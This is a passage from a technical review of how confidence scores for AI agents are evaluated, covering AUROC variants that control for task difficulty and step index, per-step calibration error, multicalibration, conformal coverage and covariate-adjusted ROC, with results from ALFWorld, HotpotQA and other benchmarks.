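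Zhou and colleagues also found that the average certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty nearly as well as averages over longer stretches did. Information about which answer to a question was correct was nearly absent in short openings and stronger near the end. The difficulty result seems to conflict with Bulut's finding that difficulty information fades after a few tokens, but Bulut's probe read the internal state at a single point. Zhou and colleagues averaged over every token so far, so a small signal at each token could add up.

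### Four measures for a live agent

Agents add the step index as a further complication, because a score can rank two steps correctly just because one comes earlier. Hathidara separated these effects with four versions of AUROC. All of them treat each step as one prediction and give it the outcome of the attempt it belongs to:

- *Pooled AUROC* compares any step from a successful attempt with any step from a failed one.
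- *Between-task AUROC* first replaces every confidence with the average for its task. This differs from the between-task term in the split above, which compares individual scores. Averaging removes all differences between attempts and steps, so only the ranking of tasks remains.
- *Within-task AUROC* compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages the results over tasks.
- *Depth-matched AUROC* compares attempts at the same task and only at the same step index.

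Hathidara computed them over all steps, over the first three, and at the first step alone. The baseline scores each step as minus its index, so earlier steps look safer. The table shows the results for untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 128 ALFWorld tasks.

| Measure | Steps | Stated confidence | Step-index baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.499 |
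| Within-task | All | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched | All | 0.633 | 0.500 |

The baseline wins over all steps because failed attempts last longer. Suppose every successful attempt takes 10 steps and every failed one takes 50. Of the steps in failed attempts, 80% come later than any step in a successful attempt, so the baseline ranks all pairs involving them correctly. The other 20% cover the same ten positions as the successes and give an even split. The AUROC is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. In general, for successes of $n$ steps and failures of $m$ steps, with $m$ larger, it is

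$$1 - \frac{n}{2m}.$$

When the comparison covers only the first three steps, every attempt that lasts at least three steps contributes one step at each position, whatever its outcome. The baseline then cannot separate successful attempts from failed ones, and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

Hathidara's figures allow a rough check of the formula. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but those attempts contained only 5.7% of all steps, so they were on average about a quarter as long as failed ones. For that ratio, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.88. The measured value of 0.817 is lower, as one would expect if successful attempts vary in length, because the longest ones contribute the most steps and those steps come late.

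Comparing attempts at the same task does not remove the effect of length. The step index still reaches 0.750 in the third row of the table, because a failed attempt usually takes longer than a successful one at the same task. Only the depth-matched measure, or a window short enough that nearly all attempts reach its end, holds both difficulty and the step index fixed.

### What live training changed

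After the offline experiments, Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, six at a time on each task. Four versions of the training rewarded accurate confidence, using a form of the Brier score plus a term that affected how spread out the confidences were. A control version rewarded the agent only for writing its confidence in the right format. The table gives the change in AUROC from the untrained agent across the four versions.

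| Measure | Steps | Range of changes | Versions whose interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | +0.048 to +0.101 | 4 of 4 |
| Between-task | First three | +0.023 to +0.072 | 1 of 4 |
| Within-task | First three | −0.092 to −0.026 | 0 of 4 |
| Depth-matched | All | −0.026 to +0.052 | 0 of 4 |

A typical evaluation using pooled AUROC would have counted four successes. Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test in advance, and no version passed it. After the split, the only gain found was in ranking tasks against each other, and it was clear in just one version.

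The first step gives better evidence that the gain comes from differences between tasks. The agent states its first confidence after choosing an action but before the environment responds, so all attempts at a task start from identical information. Pooled AUROC at this step rose with training from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed between 0.450 and 0.602, with every interval including 0.5. In a separate check with randomness in its output switched off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% on the first step of all 64 tasks. Training taught it to state different confidences for different tasks from the first step.

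The training procedure helps to explain this. It compared the reward for each step with the average for the six attempts at that task. When all six failed, the agent had no success to compare with the failures, so it could not learn from that group to tell good attempts from bad ones. Lower confidence still earned more reward than higher confidence, so the agent learned to lower its confidence on that kind of task at every step, including the first.

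In TextWorld, by contrast, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step (interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps (0.010 to 0.130). The gain was no longer detectable over the first five steps. Attempts at the same task start from identical information, so a real gain at the first step would have to come from the agent recognising whether its own first action was a good choice.

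The absolute figures are less encouraging. Over the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.476 for the untrained agent, 0.506 for the trained one and 0.517 for the control. The intervals for the untrained and trained agents both included 0.5. Training seems to have raised the figure from slightly below chance to about chance. Hathidara adds that some of the gain may come from formatting. The evaluation counted a missing or badly formatted confidence as 50%, and training made such steps rarer. A comparison with the control could not separate this effect from an improvement in the confidence itself. The result is weak evidence that agents can learn to predict how an attempt will end, and the experiment is worth repeating with more tasks.

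### Which tasks count

Within-task AUROC has its own difficulties, starting with the tasks that contribute to it. A task counts only if its attempts include at least one success and one failure. If the agent solves a task with probability $q$, the chance that $r$ attempts have mixed outcomes is

$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r.$$

With four attempts, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 88% for a task that the agent solves half the time and 34% for one it solves 90% of the time. Within-task results therefore mostly describe tasks of middling difficulty, and the range widens as attempts are added. In the LiveClawBench data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, each model made three attempts at each task, and 21.9% of the combinations of model and task had mixed outcomes. Each mixed combination gives only two success-failure pairs, so its AUROC must be 0, 0.5 or 1 unless scores tie.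 Only the average over hundreds of combinations is informative.

Hathidara had just two or three mixed tasks in a live WebShop experiment, where the agent succeeded in under 2% of its attempts, and so could not estimate within-task AUROC there. In ALFWorld there were 15 to 20 mixed tasks for each version of the agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how much the figure would vary if the score were pure noise:

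$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_u S_u F_u (S_u + F_u + 1)/12}}{\sum_u S_u F_u}$$

For 20 tasks with two successes in six attempts each, $\sigma$ is 0.060. The true AUROC would have to be about $0.5 + 2.8\sigma$, or 0.67, to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a signal. Detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 would take about 230 such tasks, so a null result from 20 mixed tasks does not rule out a useful signal. With 142 mixed tasks and ten attempts at each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could detect within-task AUROCs of 0.554 or more.

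Training or changing the agent also changes which tasks are mixed. One of Hathidara's trained ALFWorld agents had a within-task AUROC of 0.657, against 0.606 for the untrained agent, but this apparent gain came from a different set of tasks. The untrained agent had 20 mixed tasks and the trained agent had 19, and they shared only 11. On those 11 tasks, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.026 lower.

With so few tasks, results can change sign. Another version was 0.127 better than the format-only control over the first three steps, on five tasks (interval 0.062 to 0.189). When Hathidara gave each attempt a single score, the same version was 0.246 worse than the untrained agent, on seven tasks (interval −0.489 to −0.021). The paper reports about 100 such comparisons, so a few intervals would exclude zero by chance.

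Comparing within-task with between-task performance raises a similar problem. Tasks that the agent always or never solves affect only the between-task score, and they are the easiest to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average certainty. For the logit gap, this probability was 0.740 over all questions, while the same-question AUROC was 0.615 when each question counted equally. When they kept only questions with mixed outcomes, 0.740 fell to 0.666, and the interval for the remaining difference included zero. Part of the gap between ranking questions and ranking answers therefore comes from questions that are always or never solved.

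### How the tasks are weighted

Researchers have averaged within-task results in three ways. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of success-failure pairs, which is the only weighting that makes the within-task and between-task parts combine exactly into the pooled AUROC. Hathidara gives equal weight to every task that has both successes and failures. Bulut chose in advance to weight problems by their number of failures, and also reported results with pair weighting.

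Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.5 on a task with five successes and five failures, and 0.9 on a task with nine successes and one failure. Averaging the two AUROCs with equal weights gives 0.70. Weighting by the number of success-failure pairs (25 and 9) gives 0.61, and weighting by the number of failures gives 0.57. In Bulut's data, the signal was concentrated in problems where failures were rare, and both pair and failure weighting give those problems the least weight.

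In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the logit gap's within-question AUROC is 0.615 with equal weighting and 0.583 with pair weighting. That difference of 0.03 is as large as many differences between competing methods, so readers need to know how two papers weighted their tasks before comparing their within-task figures. Both weightings are valid. Equal weighting describes performance on a typical mixed task, while pair weighting describes performance on a typical pair, so tasks with many attempts and a nearly even split of successes and failures count for more.

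### Estimating difficulty from the same attempts

A difficulty baseline needs a success rate for each task, and the way this rate is estimated can distort both halves of the split. If the estimate includes the attempt being scored, that attempt's outcome leaks into the baseline. Suppose every task is equally hard and the agent makes four attempts at each, with a 50% chance of success each time. Difficulty then gives no information about which attempts succeed, so its true AUROC is 0.5. But a successful attempt raises its own task's observed rate by 0.25 compared with a failure, so scoring attempts by observed rate gives a pooled AUROC of 0.77.

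The usual fix is to leave out the attempt being scored and use the success rate of the other attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed both versions on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with four attempts per task and 18 combinations of domain, model and agent set-up. The median AUROC was 0.954 with the attempt included and 0.855 with it left out. Three attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so 0.855 is probably lower than a perfect estimate would achieve.

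Leaving the attempt out causes a different problem within a task. If the agent solves a task in 9 of 10 attempts, each success scores 8/9, because eight of the other nine attempts succeeded, and the failure scores 9/9. In general, with $S$ successes in $k$ attempts, a success scores $(S-1)/(k-1)$ and a failure scores $S/(k-1)$. Bulut points out that failures therefore rank above successes on every task with mixed outcomes. The within-task AUROC is 0, although the baseline has no information about the attempt and should score 0.5.

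This hardly affects a pooled AUROC, because only a tiny share of its pairs come from the same task, but it makes a within-task AUROC meaningless for any predictor that includes the leave-one-out rate. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could not give a within-task AUROC for their combined predictor, which reached 0.923 on LiveClawBench. For difficulty alone, they used each task's ordinary average, which is the same for every attempt at that task and so correctly gives 0.5.

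With enough attempts, an evaluator can avoid both distortions by splitting each task's attempts into two groups, using one to estimate the task's success rate and the other to compute every AUROC. The rate is then the same for all the scored attempts at a task and independent of their outcomes, so a combined predictor can have a valid within-task AUROC. Splitting makes the difficulty estimate noisier and leaves fewer mixed tasks, which is hard to accept with three or four attempts per task but reasonable with ten or more.

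## Calibration at each step, run length and task type

Comparing attempts at the same task shows whether a score ranks them correctly. An operator who reads the score as a probability also needs it to be calibrated. Pooling can mislead about calibration too, because overconfidence in some groups of runs can cancel underconfidence in others.

Suppose an agent gives itself a 50% chance of success at every step of every run. An evaluator collects 1,000 of these forecasts, 600 from early steps and 400 from late ones. Of the early forecasts, 420 come from runs that go on to succeed (70%). Of the late ones, 80 do (20%). That makes 500 successes in 1,000 forecasts of 50%, so the pooled ECE is 0. But the agent is underconfident by 0.2 early in its runs and overconfident by 0.3 late in them, and the errors offset each other exactly:

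$$0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0$$

The Brier score is 0.25, while forecasts of 70% early and 20% late would score 0.19. An operator who stops every run whose stated chance of success falls below 40% would never stop a run, although 80% of the late forecasts come from runs that fail.

### Calibration error at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues use the word checkpoint for any moment in a run at which an evaluator records the forecast. In their experiments every step is a checkpoint. They count a run score as calibrated only if, for every step index $t$ separately,

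$$P(Y=1 \mid c_t = r) = r \quad\text{for every confidence } r,$$

where the probability covers only the runs that reach step $t$. The agent in the example fails this test at both stages.

Their summary measure, which they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, is weaker. It puts the checkpoints of all runs in one pile, sorts them into bins by confidence and compares each with the final outcome of its run. With $c_{j,t}$ for the confidence of run $j$ at step $t$, and $n_m$ of the $n$ checkpoints in bin $m$, it is

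$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{(j,t)\in m}\bigl(Y_j - c_{j,t}\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

When expected calibration error (ECE) is computed over all checkpoints together, checkpoints from step 1 and step 40 can share a bin, so overconfidence at one step can cancel underconfidence at the other. Long runs also get more weight, because a 50-step run contributes 50 checkpoints. When Lin and colleagues gave every run the same total weight, the ECE of stated confidence on HotpotQA rose from 0.125 to 0.147.

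The choice of checkpoints must not depend on the score under test. If the score is also used to stop runs, it determines which late checkpoints exist, so Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to turn off score-based stopping or correct for it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a similar name for a different measure. It reduces each run to its last, average or lowest step confidence and computes ECE across runs. For a plain ReAct agent on one data set, the three choices gave ECEs of 0.306, 0.286 and 0.255. Because each run is reduced to a single number, these ECEs cannot show at which steps the forecasts were wrong.

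To prevent cancellation between steps, Lin and colleagues divide the checkpoints into $K$ groups, such as all those at step 3, compute the ECE of each group separately, and report the mean and the worst:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1 + \dots + \text{ECE}_K}{K}, \qquad \text{worst} = \max(\text{ECE}_1, \dots, \text{ECE}_K)$$

In the example these are 0.25 and 0.30. The worst group's ECE can never be lower than the pooled ECE, because the pooled gap in each bin is a weighted average of the groups' gaps. The mean can be lower because it gives every group equal weight, so readers need the group sizes to interpret it. For example, if 900 checkpoints have an ECE of 0.20 and another 100, in different confidence bins, have an ECE of 0, the pooled ECE is 0.18 and the mean is 0.10.

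The signed gap is simpler still. It is the mean stated confidence in a group minus the group's success rate. At step $t$, with $n_t$ runs still going,

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j\,:\,T_j \ge t}\bigl(c_{j,t} - Y_j\bigr),$$

where $T_j$ is the length of run $j$. A positive gap means overconfidence. It needs no bins, and it shows the direction of the error, which an ECE discards.

### Small groups and a calibrated reference

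Dividing the data into groups inflates ECE, because ECE is biased upward in small samples. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives every forecast a 50% chance of success. In a group of 400 independent forecasts, the observed success rate will typically miss 50% by about 0.02. In a group of 25, it will miss by about 0.08. ECE takes the absolute value of each miss, so chance misses in opposite directions don't cancel. Dividing the 400 forecasts into 16 groups of 25 therefore raises the mean ECE from about 0.02 to 0.08, and the highest ECE among the 16 groups will typically be about 0.20.

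Lin and colleagues simulated how large this effect would be in their HotpotQA runs if the forecaster were calibrated at every step. They used the same number of runs at each step and the same bins, and recorded the ratio of the worst group's ECE to the pooled ECE. Across 20,000 simulations, the median ratio was 2.20, and 95% of the ratios fell between 1.13 and 5.02. A worst group with twice the pooled ECE is therefore no evidence of a problem at that step.

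| Score on HotpotQA (Qwen2.5-32B) | Pooled ECE | Mean over steps | Worst step | Worst ÷ pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.196 | 0.289 | 2.3 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.125 | 0.260 | 9.3 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.124 | 0.167 | 2.0 |
| Step index | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.153 | 3.3 |

Only the recalibrated confidence falls outside the simulated range. The stated chance of success has a ratio of 2.3, close to the median for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so this test gives no reason to suspect that its errors depend on the step, although the signed gaps do.

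### Overconfidence late in a run

The table shows the stated chance of success over the course of the same 300 runs. The last row gives the signed gap after isotonic recalibration on all steps together.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean stated chance | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
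| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The gap between confidence and success rises at every step, from −0.166 to +0.320. Averaged over all 954 checkpoints it is only +0.013, so overall confidence almost matches overall success. The gap is −0.096 for steps 1 and 2 combined and +0.286 for steps 4 to 6. The late gap exceeded the early gap in all 5,000 resamples of the runs.

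The ECE comparison did not show this, partly because Lin and colleagues computed ECEs only for steps with at least 30 checkpoints. That rule is sensible for a binned measure, but it excluded steps 5 and 6, which have the largest gaps. A signed gap is still usable in smaller groups. At step 6, the agent's average stated chance of success was 45%, but only two of 15 runs succeeded. If each run had a 45% chance, two or fewer successes would occur only about 1% of the time.

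The same rise appeared in all four combinations of model and test bed:

| Test bed and agent | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.301 | +0.832 |

The ALFWorld figures compare the first ten steps with the last ten of a 50-step budget. Llama's late gap of +0.832 means that its average stated chance of success was at least 83%, and that at most 17% of the runs still going succeeded. Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints and has a wide interval, from +0.333 to +0.843. The early gaps differ in sign, so a developer cannot assume that an agent will start out underconfident. The late overconfidence is more consistent, but the data cover only four configurations, and the long runs all come from one simulated household.

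An agent can become overconfident late in a run without raising its stated confidence. Suppose an agent states a 60% chance of success at every step of 100 runs, and 60 runs succeed within 20 steps while the other 40 fail at step 50. The stated chance minus the success rate is 0 at step 1 and +0.60 at step 45, because only failing runs are left. On HotpotQA, the agent lowered its stated chance from 0.842 at step 3 to 0.453 at step 6, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell further, from 0.680 to 0.133. Whatever causes the gap, the forecast is wrong for anyone watching a live run, because lasting this long is itself evidence that the run will fail.

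Confidence in individual actions can drift the other way, toward underconfidence. At each ALFWorld step, the agents also stated how likely their current action was to be correct, which Lin and colleagues checked against the environment's planner. Qwen3.5-9B understated this likelihood by 0.225 early in its runs and 0.311 late, and Llama-3.1-8B understated it by 0.107 and 0.133. At late steps, the same agent was therefore underconfident about its actions and overconfident about its runs. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that common measures of confidence in the next action were not consistently calibrated at different depths of a run, using GPT-5.4 on the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately for each kind of confidence.

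### Why pooled recalibration leaves the drift

Isotonic recalibration cut the pooled ECE on HotpotQA from 0.125 to 0.028, but it shrank the calibration gaps mainly at early steps. The gaps at late steps barely changed, and the gap at step 6 grew from +0.320 to +0.414.

The recalibration map receives only the stated confidence, not the step. At step 1 the agent's average stated confidence was 0.490, and 66% of runs succeeded. At step 6 it was 0.453, and 13% succeeded. The map must give these similar confidences similar forecasts, and since most checkpoints come from the first three steps, it fits those. After recalibration, the average forecast lies between 0.55 and 0.69 at every step, while the success rate ranges from 0.13 to 0.68. A map that also used the step index could correct this, but it would have only 15 runs to learn from at step 6.

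The same difficulty arises in training an agent to state better confidences. Hathidara reports calibration for the four versions of the live ALFWorld training, over the first three steps and over whole runs. About 20% of the first three steps come from successful attempts, compared with only about 5% of all steps.

| Training reward | Mean confidence, first three steps | ECE, first three steps | Mean confidence, all steps | ECE, all steps |
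|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.477 | 0.277 | 0.475 | 0.419 |
| Brier | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.161 | 0.115 |
| Balanced Brier | 0.183 | 0.054 | 0.163 | 0.114 |
| Brier, dispersed | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.054 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersed | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.082 | 0.053 |

The balanced versions give successes and failures equal weight, and the dispersed versions add a reward for confidences far from the task's average. All four trained agents are better calibrated than the untrained one, but the two that look best over all steps look worst over the first three. The confidences of these two are close to the 5% success rate for whole runs, which makes them too low for the opening steps. The other two match the early rate of 20% and are too high later. The success rate fell much more between the early steps and the whole run than any version's average confidence did, so each version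 could match only one of the two rates. Choosing a version by all-step ECE would therefore select an agent whose confidence is too low when an operator first has to decide whether to let a run continue.

### Step index or fraction of the run

A live monitor can group forecasts by step index, bands of steps, or the share of the budget already used. Many studies instead group by $t/T$, the fraction of the run completed, which a live monitor cannot compute.

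The two groupings can give different results for the same forecasts. On HotpotQA, the agent is underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs, because only runs of four or more steps have a checkpoint in that quarter. A three-step run is already a third complete at its first step. Each longer run contributes its first step, which gives 55 checkpoints, and only 34.5% of those runs succeeded. Across all runs, the agent stated an average chance of success of 0.490 at step 1. If it stated about the same for the 55 longer runs, whose length could not be known at that point, it was overconfident about them by roughly 0.15.

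Grouping by fraction has the advantage that, if each run is sampled at the same fractions, every group contains the same runs. The success rate therefore stays constant, and any drift must come from the agent's confidence. Li and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence in web-research runs was 15 points higher at the last step than in the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded, and 6 points lower when it failed. The drop in failed runs contrasts with Lin and colleagues' finding that overconfidence grew with the step index.

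These results are compatible. An agent can become more realistic about a run as the run nears its end and still be far too confident at step 45, because most runs that get that far fail. The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show how much of the late gap comes from the change in which runs are still going. The step-index figures are the relevant ones for a live monitor.

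Leaving out runs that hit the step limit distorts either grouping. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (*Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*) found that restricting a WebShop evaluation to completed runs dropped 47.08% of the sample. The dropped runs were about three times as long as the others, so the restriction removes most of the evidence about late steps.

### Task type

Errors can also cancel between types of task. Qwen3.5-9B succeeds on 96.7% of ALFWorld's easiest chores and 13.5% of its hardest. With equal numbers of each, a forecast of 55% for every run would have an ECE of about 0, but its signed gap would be −0.42 on the easiest chores and +0.42 on the hardest.

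Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this kind of cancellation in Laya, a classifier that reads a text and gives a probability for each option on a list. Its pooled ECE on 1,065 questions was 0.073, but when they grouped the questions by type and number of options, the mean ECE over groups was 0.143. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with more than ten options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five.

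The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a constant below 1 moves them further apart. Using one constant for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 because the two large groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate constant for each group lowered the mean group ECE to 0.073.

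Khan and Misri simulated a system that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, aiming for at most 10% errors. With the original confidences and one threshold for all groups, it answered 6.9% of the questions. Recalibrating each group separately raised this to 46.3%. Keeping the original confidences but setting a separate threshold for each group raised it to 45.4%, with about the same error rate. Most of the gain therefore came from treating the groups separately rather than from correcting the confidences. An operator who knows the category of an agent's task could begin by setting a threshold for each category.

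Ten labelled questions per group were nearly enough to fit one constant, while more flexible maps needed between 20 and 80. When Khan and Misri held out each of their seven question sets in turn, the mean group ECE after recalibration rose from 0.073 to 0.099. Separate constants helped 31 of 33 versions of the model on random splits but only 21 when a whole question set was new. Another language model wrote the questions and labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to real use.

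They also compared each group with a simulated, perfectly calibrated forecaster, which would have an ECE of up to about 0.05 on the largest group (681 questions) and up to 0.20 on a group of 25. Two of their four groups were within the simulated range for their size, so the data could not show whether those groups needed correcting.

In agent runs, step number and task type are correlated. Hard tasks last longer, so they make up more of the late checkpoints. An agent that fails to recognise hard tasks will therefore look overconfident at late steps, even if its forecasts are right for each type. Separating the effects of step and task type requires grouping checkpoints by both.

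### Calibration within groups

Write $G$ for the group, which might be a step index, a task category or a combination. Calibration given the group requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid c=r,\; G=g) = r \quad\text{for every } r \text{ and } g.$$

If this holds, 70% of the web tasks on which the agent's stated confidence is 70% at step 10 succeed. Lin and colleagues define a calibrated run score by the same condition, with scores grouped by step index.

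A zero signed gap in every group is a weaker condition, which *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) calls multiaccuracy. It requires the forecasts to be right on average in each group, so errors within a group can still cancel. If half the forecasts at step 5 are 90% where the true rate is 70%, and the other half are 30% where the true rate is 50%, the signed gap at step 5 is 0. An evaluator should therefore report both the signed gap and the ECE for each group that is large enough.

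One can meet the condition for separate groups by fitting a map for each. That no longer works when groups overlap, because a checkpoint might belong at once to the coding tasks, the steps after 20 and the runs with high token use, and it gets only one forecast. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration for such cases in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their concern was fairness. A predictor can be calibrated for a protected group as a whole and still treat a recognisable part of it wrongly. For a collection $\mathcal C$ of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$, the condition is essentially

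$$\bigl|\,E[\,Y - c \mid c=r,\; x\in S\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal C \text{ and every } r,$$

where $x$ is everything known at the checkpoint. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level with a large gap, shifts those forecasts, and repeats until no large gap remains.

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the collection. Suppose a forecast is always 50%, and runs on coding tasks succeed 70% of the time at early steps and 30% at late ones, with the rates reversed for web tasks. If the four combinations of task and step are equally common, the forecast is multicalibrated over four overlapping groups (coding, web, early steps and late steps), but it is off by 20 percentage points in every combination. Someone who cares about late coding steps has to include them as a group.

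Splitting the runs into more groups leaves fewer runs in each. Only 55 HotpotQA runs reached step 4, so ten confidence bins at that step would hold five or six runs each. ALFWorld runs are longer, but the 512 runs are spread over six types of chore, which leaves about 85 runs per type, from about 22 games. Within a type, ten confidence bins in any band of steps would hold at most eight or nine runs each on average, from two or three games. Lin and colleagues say they report the mean and worst step for this reason, since doing so avoids conditioning on confidence and step together for each verdict.

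Formal guarantees are limited in the same way. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) covers only groups that make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, and only ranges of confidence that contain at least a share $\psi$ of their group. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\psi = 0.1$, the smallest case covered is 0.5% of the data. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 0.1 takes about 96 independent runs, so collecting enough data for that case takes about 19,000 runs if each run contributes one checkpoint. Very late steps, where overconfidence tends to be worst, are the first to fall below these limits.

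### Coverage within groups

Conformal prediction outputs a set of outcomes that contains the true one at least a chosen share of the time, rather than correcting the probability. For a run, the set is "success", "failure" or both.

The method scores how badly each outcome fits the confidence $c$, for instance $1-c$ for a success and $c$ for a failure. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the scores for the actual outcomes of $n$ earlier runs. The set for a new run contains every outcome with a score of at most $\hat q$. If $\hat q = 0.6$, a confidence of 0.8 gives "success", 0.2 gives "failure" and 0.5 gives both. Lin and colleagues explain that the set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

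That probability is an average over all runs. Coverage of 90% is possible if the sets are right for every one of the short runs, which make up 80% of the total, and for only half of the long ones. To rule this out, one computes a separate cut-off $\hat q_g$ from the earlier runs in each group, which guarantees

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(x) \mid G=g\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every } g.$$

This guarantee is of little use for small groups. Fifteen HotpotQA runs reached step 6. With a 90% target, the cut-off is the 15th smallest score, which is the largest. With a 95% target, the cut-off would be the 16th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method must always return both outcomes, which is correct but uninformative.

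The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which limits how it applies to agents. Steps within a run depend on one another, so each group should include only one checkpoint per run. Runs on a new task are not exchangeable with repeated attempts at an old one, and a change of model, tools or step budget also breaks exchangeability between old and new runs. A guarantee at each step does not extend to the whole run either. With 90% coverage at each of six steps, the sets could be wrong at one or more steps in up to 60% of runs. This matters if the operator stops a run the first time its set indicates failure.

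### Calibrated in every group, blind to the attempt

None of these conditions requires a score to tell attempts apart. A score that gives every attempt its task's success rate is calibrated for each task. If it instead uses the success rate among attempts at the task that reach a given step, it is calibrated for every combination of task and step, but attempts at the same task still get the same number at the same step. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) notes that, in general, a predictor can have a small calibration error without being accurate, because its output may not depend on the input at all. Raghu and colleagues describe trajectory ECE as "resolution-blind" for much the same reason. In Hathidara's live ALFWorld training, calibration improved in all four versions without any detectable gain in telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones.

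Conformal coverage has the same weakness. If 80% of the prediction sets contain both outcomes and half of the others are wrong, coverage is 90%, even though the method is right only half the time when it predicts just "success" or just "failure".

Good ranking does not make up for poor calibration. On τ²-bench, Raghu and colleagues recalibrated an agent's stated confidence with a smooth increasing curve. The AUROC changed by about 0.3 standard errors, while a score that rewards accurate probabilities throughout the run changed by about 43 standard errors. An evaluator who reported only AUROC would have seen almost no difference, even though the probabilities had changed a lot.

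Multicalibration can be a stricter requirement if some of the groups describe what happened in the attempt. Suppose that attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time if the agent has repeated a failed command by step 10, and 60% of the time otherwise. A forecast of 40% for every attempt may be right on average for that task and step, but it is 20 points too high for the attempts with a repeated command. If those attempts are included as a group, a multicalibrated forecast has to differ between attempts. But the evaluator has to think of the group in advance and needs enough repeated attempts at similar tasks to measure its success rate.

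## What a score still predicts when length and difficulty are held fixed

Several studies report scores that remain predictive after controlling for length or difficulty, but the strength of this evidence depends on the control. "Holding length fixed" can mean comparing runs at the same step or comparing finished runs of the same total length, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same score.

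### Comparing runs that share a third factor

Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy using the covariate-adjusted receiver operating characteristic curve*, describe a general method from medical statistics for adjusting the ROC curve (the curve behind AUROC) for a covariate. A covariate is a third variable, such as a patient's age. For an agent, it might be the task or the step index.

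The method starts with a separate curve for each value $x$ of the covariate. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* writes it as

$$\text{ROC}_x(t) = 1 - G_1\bigl(G_0^{-1}(1-t \mid x) \mid x\bigr),$$

where $G_0$ and $G_1$ are the distributions of the uncertainty score among successes and failures, and $t$ is the false-alarm rate. The area under this curve is $\text{AUROC}_x$, the AUROC among runs that share the value $x$. The adjusted figure averages these areas, weighting each by the share of all failures that occur at $x$:

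$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_x \frac{F_x}{\sum_{x'} F_{x'}}\,\text{AUROC}_x$$

For each failed run, one finds the share of comparable successful runs that have lower uncertainty scores, then averages those shares. If the covariate is the task, this is the within-task AUROC with each task weighted by its number of failed runs, which is how Bulut weighted problems.

In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 short runs and 20 of the 100 long runs succeed. The score that only tracks length has a pooled AUROC of 0.80 and an adjusted AUROC of 0.50. The warning flag appears in 60% of failures and 20% of successes at either length, so its pooled and adjusted AUROCs are both 0.70.

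Added value is the gain from including the score in a logistic regression that already includes length. *The information value of early career productivity in mathematics* credits this test to Janes and colleagues. Adding the flag raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86, a gain of 0.06. The 0.70 instead measures how well the flag separates runs of equal length.

### When the control removes the signal

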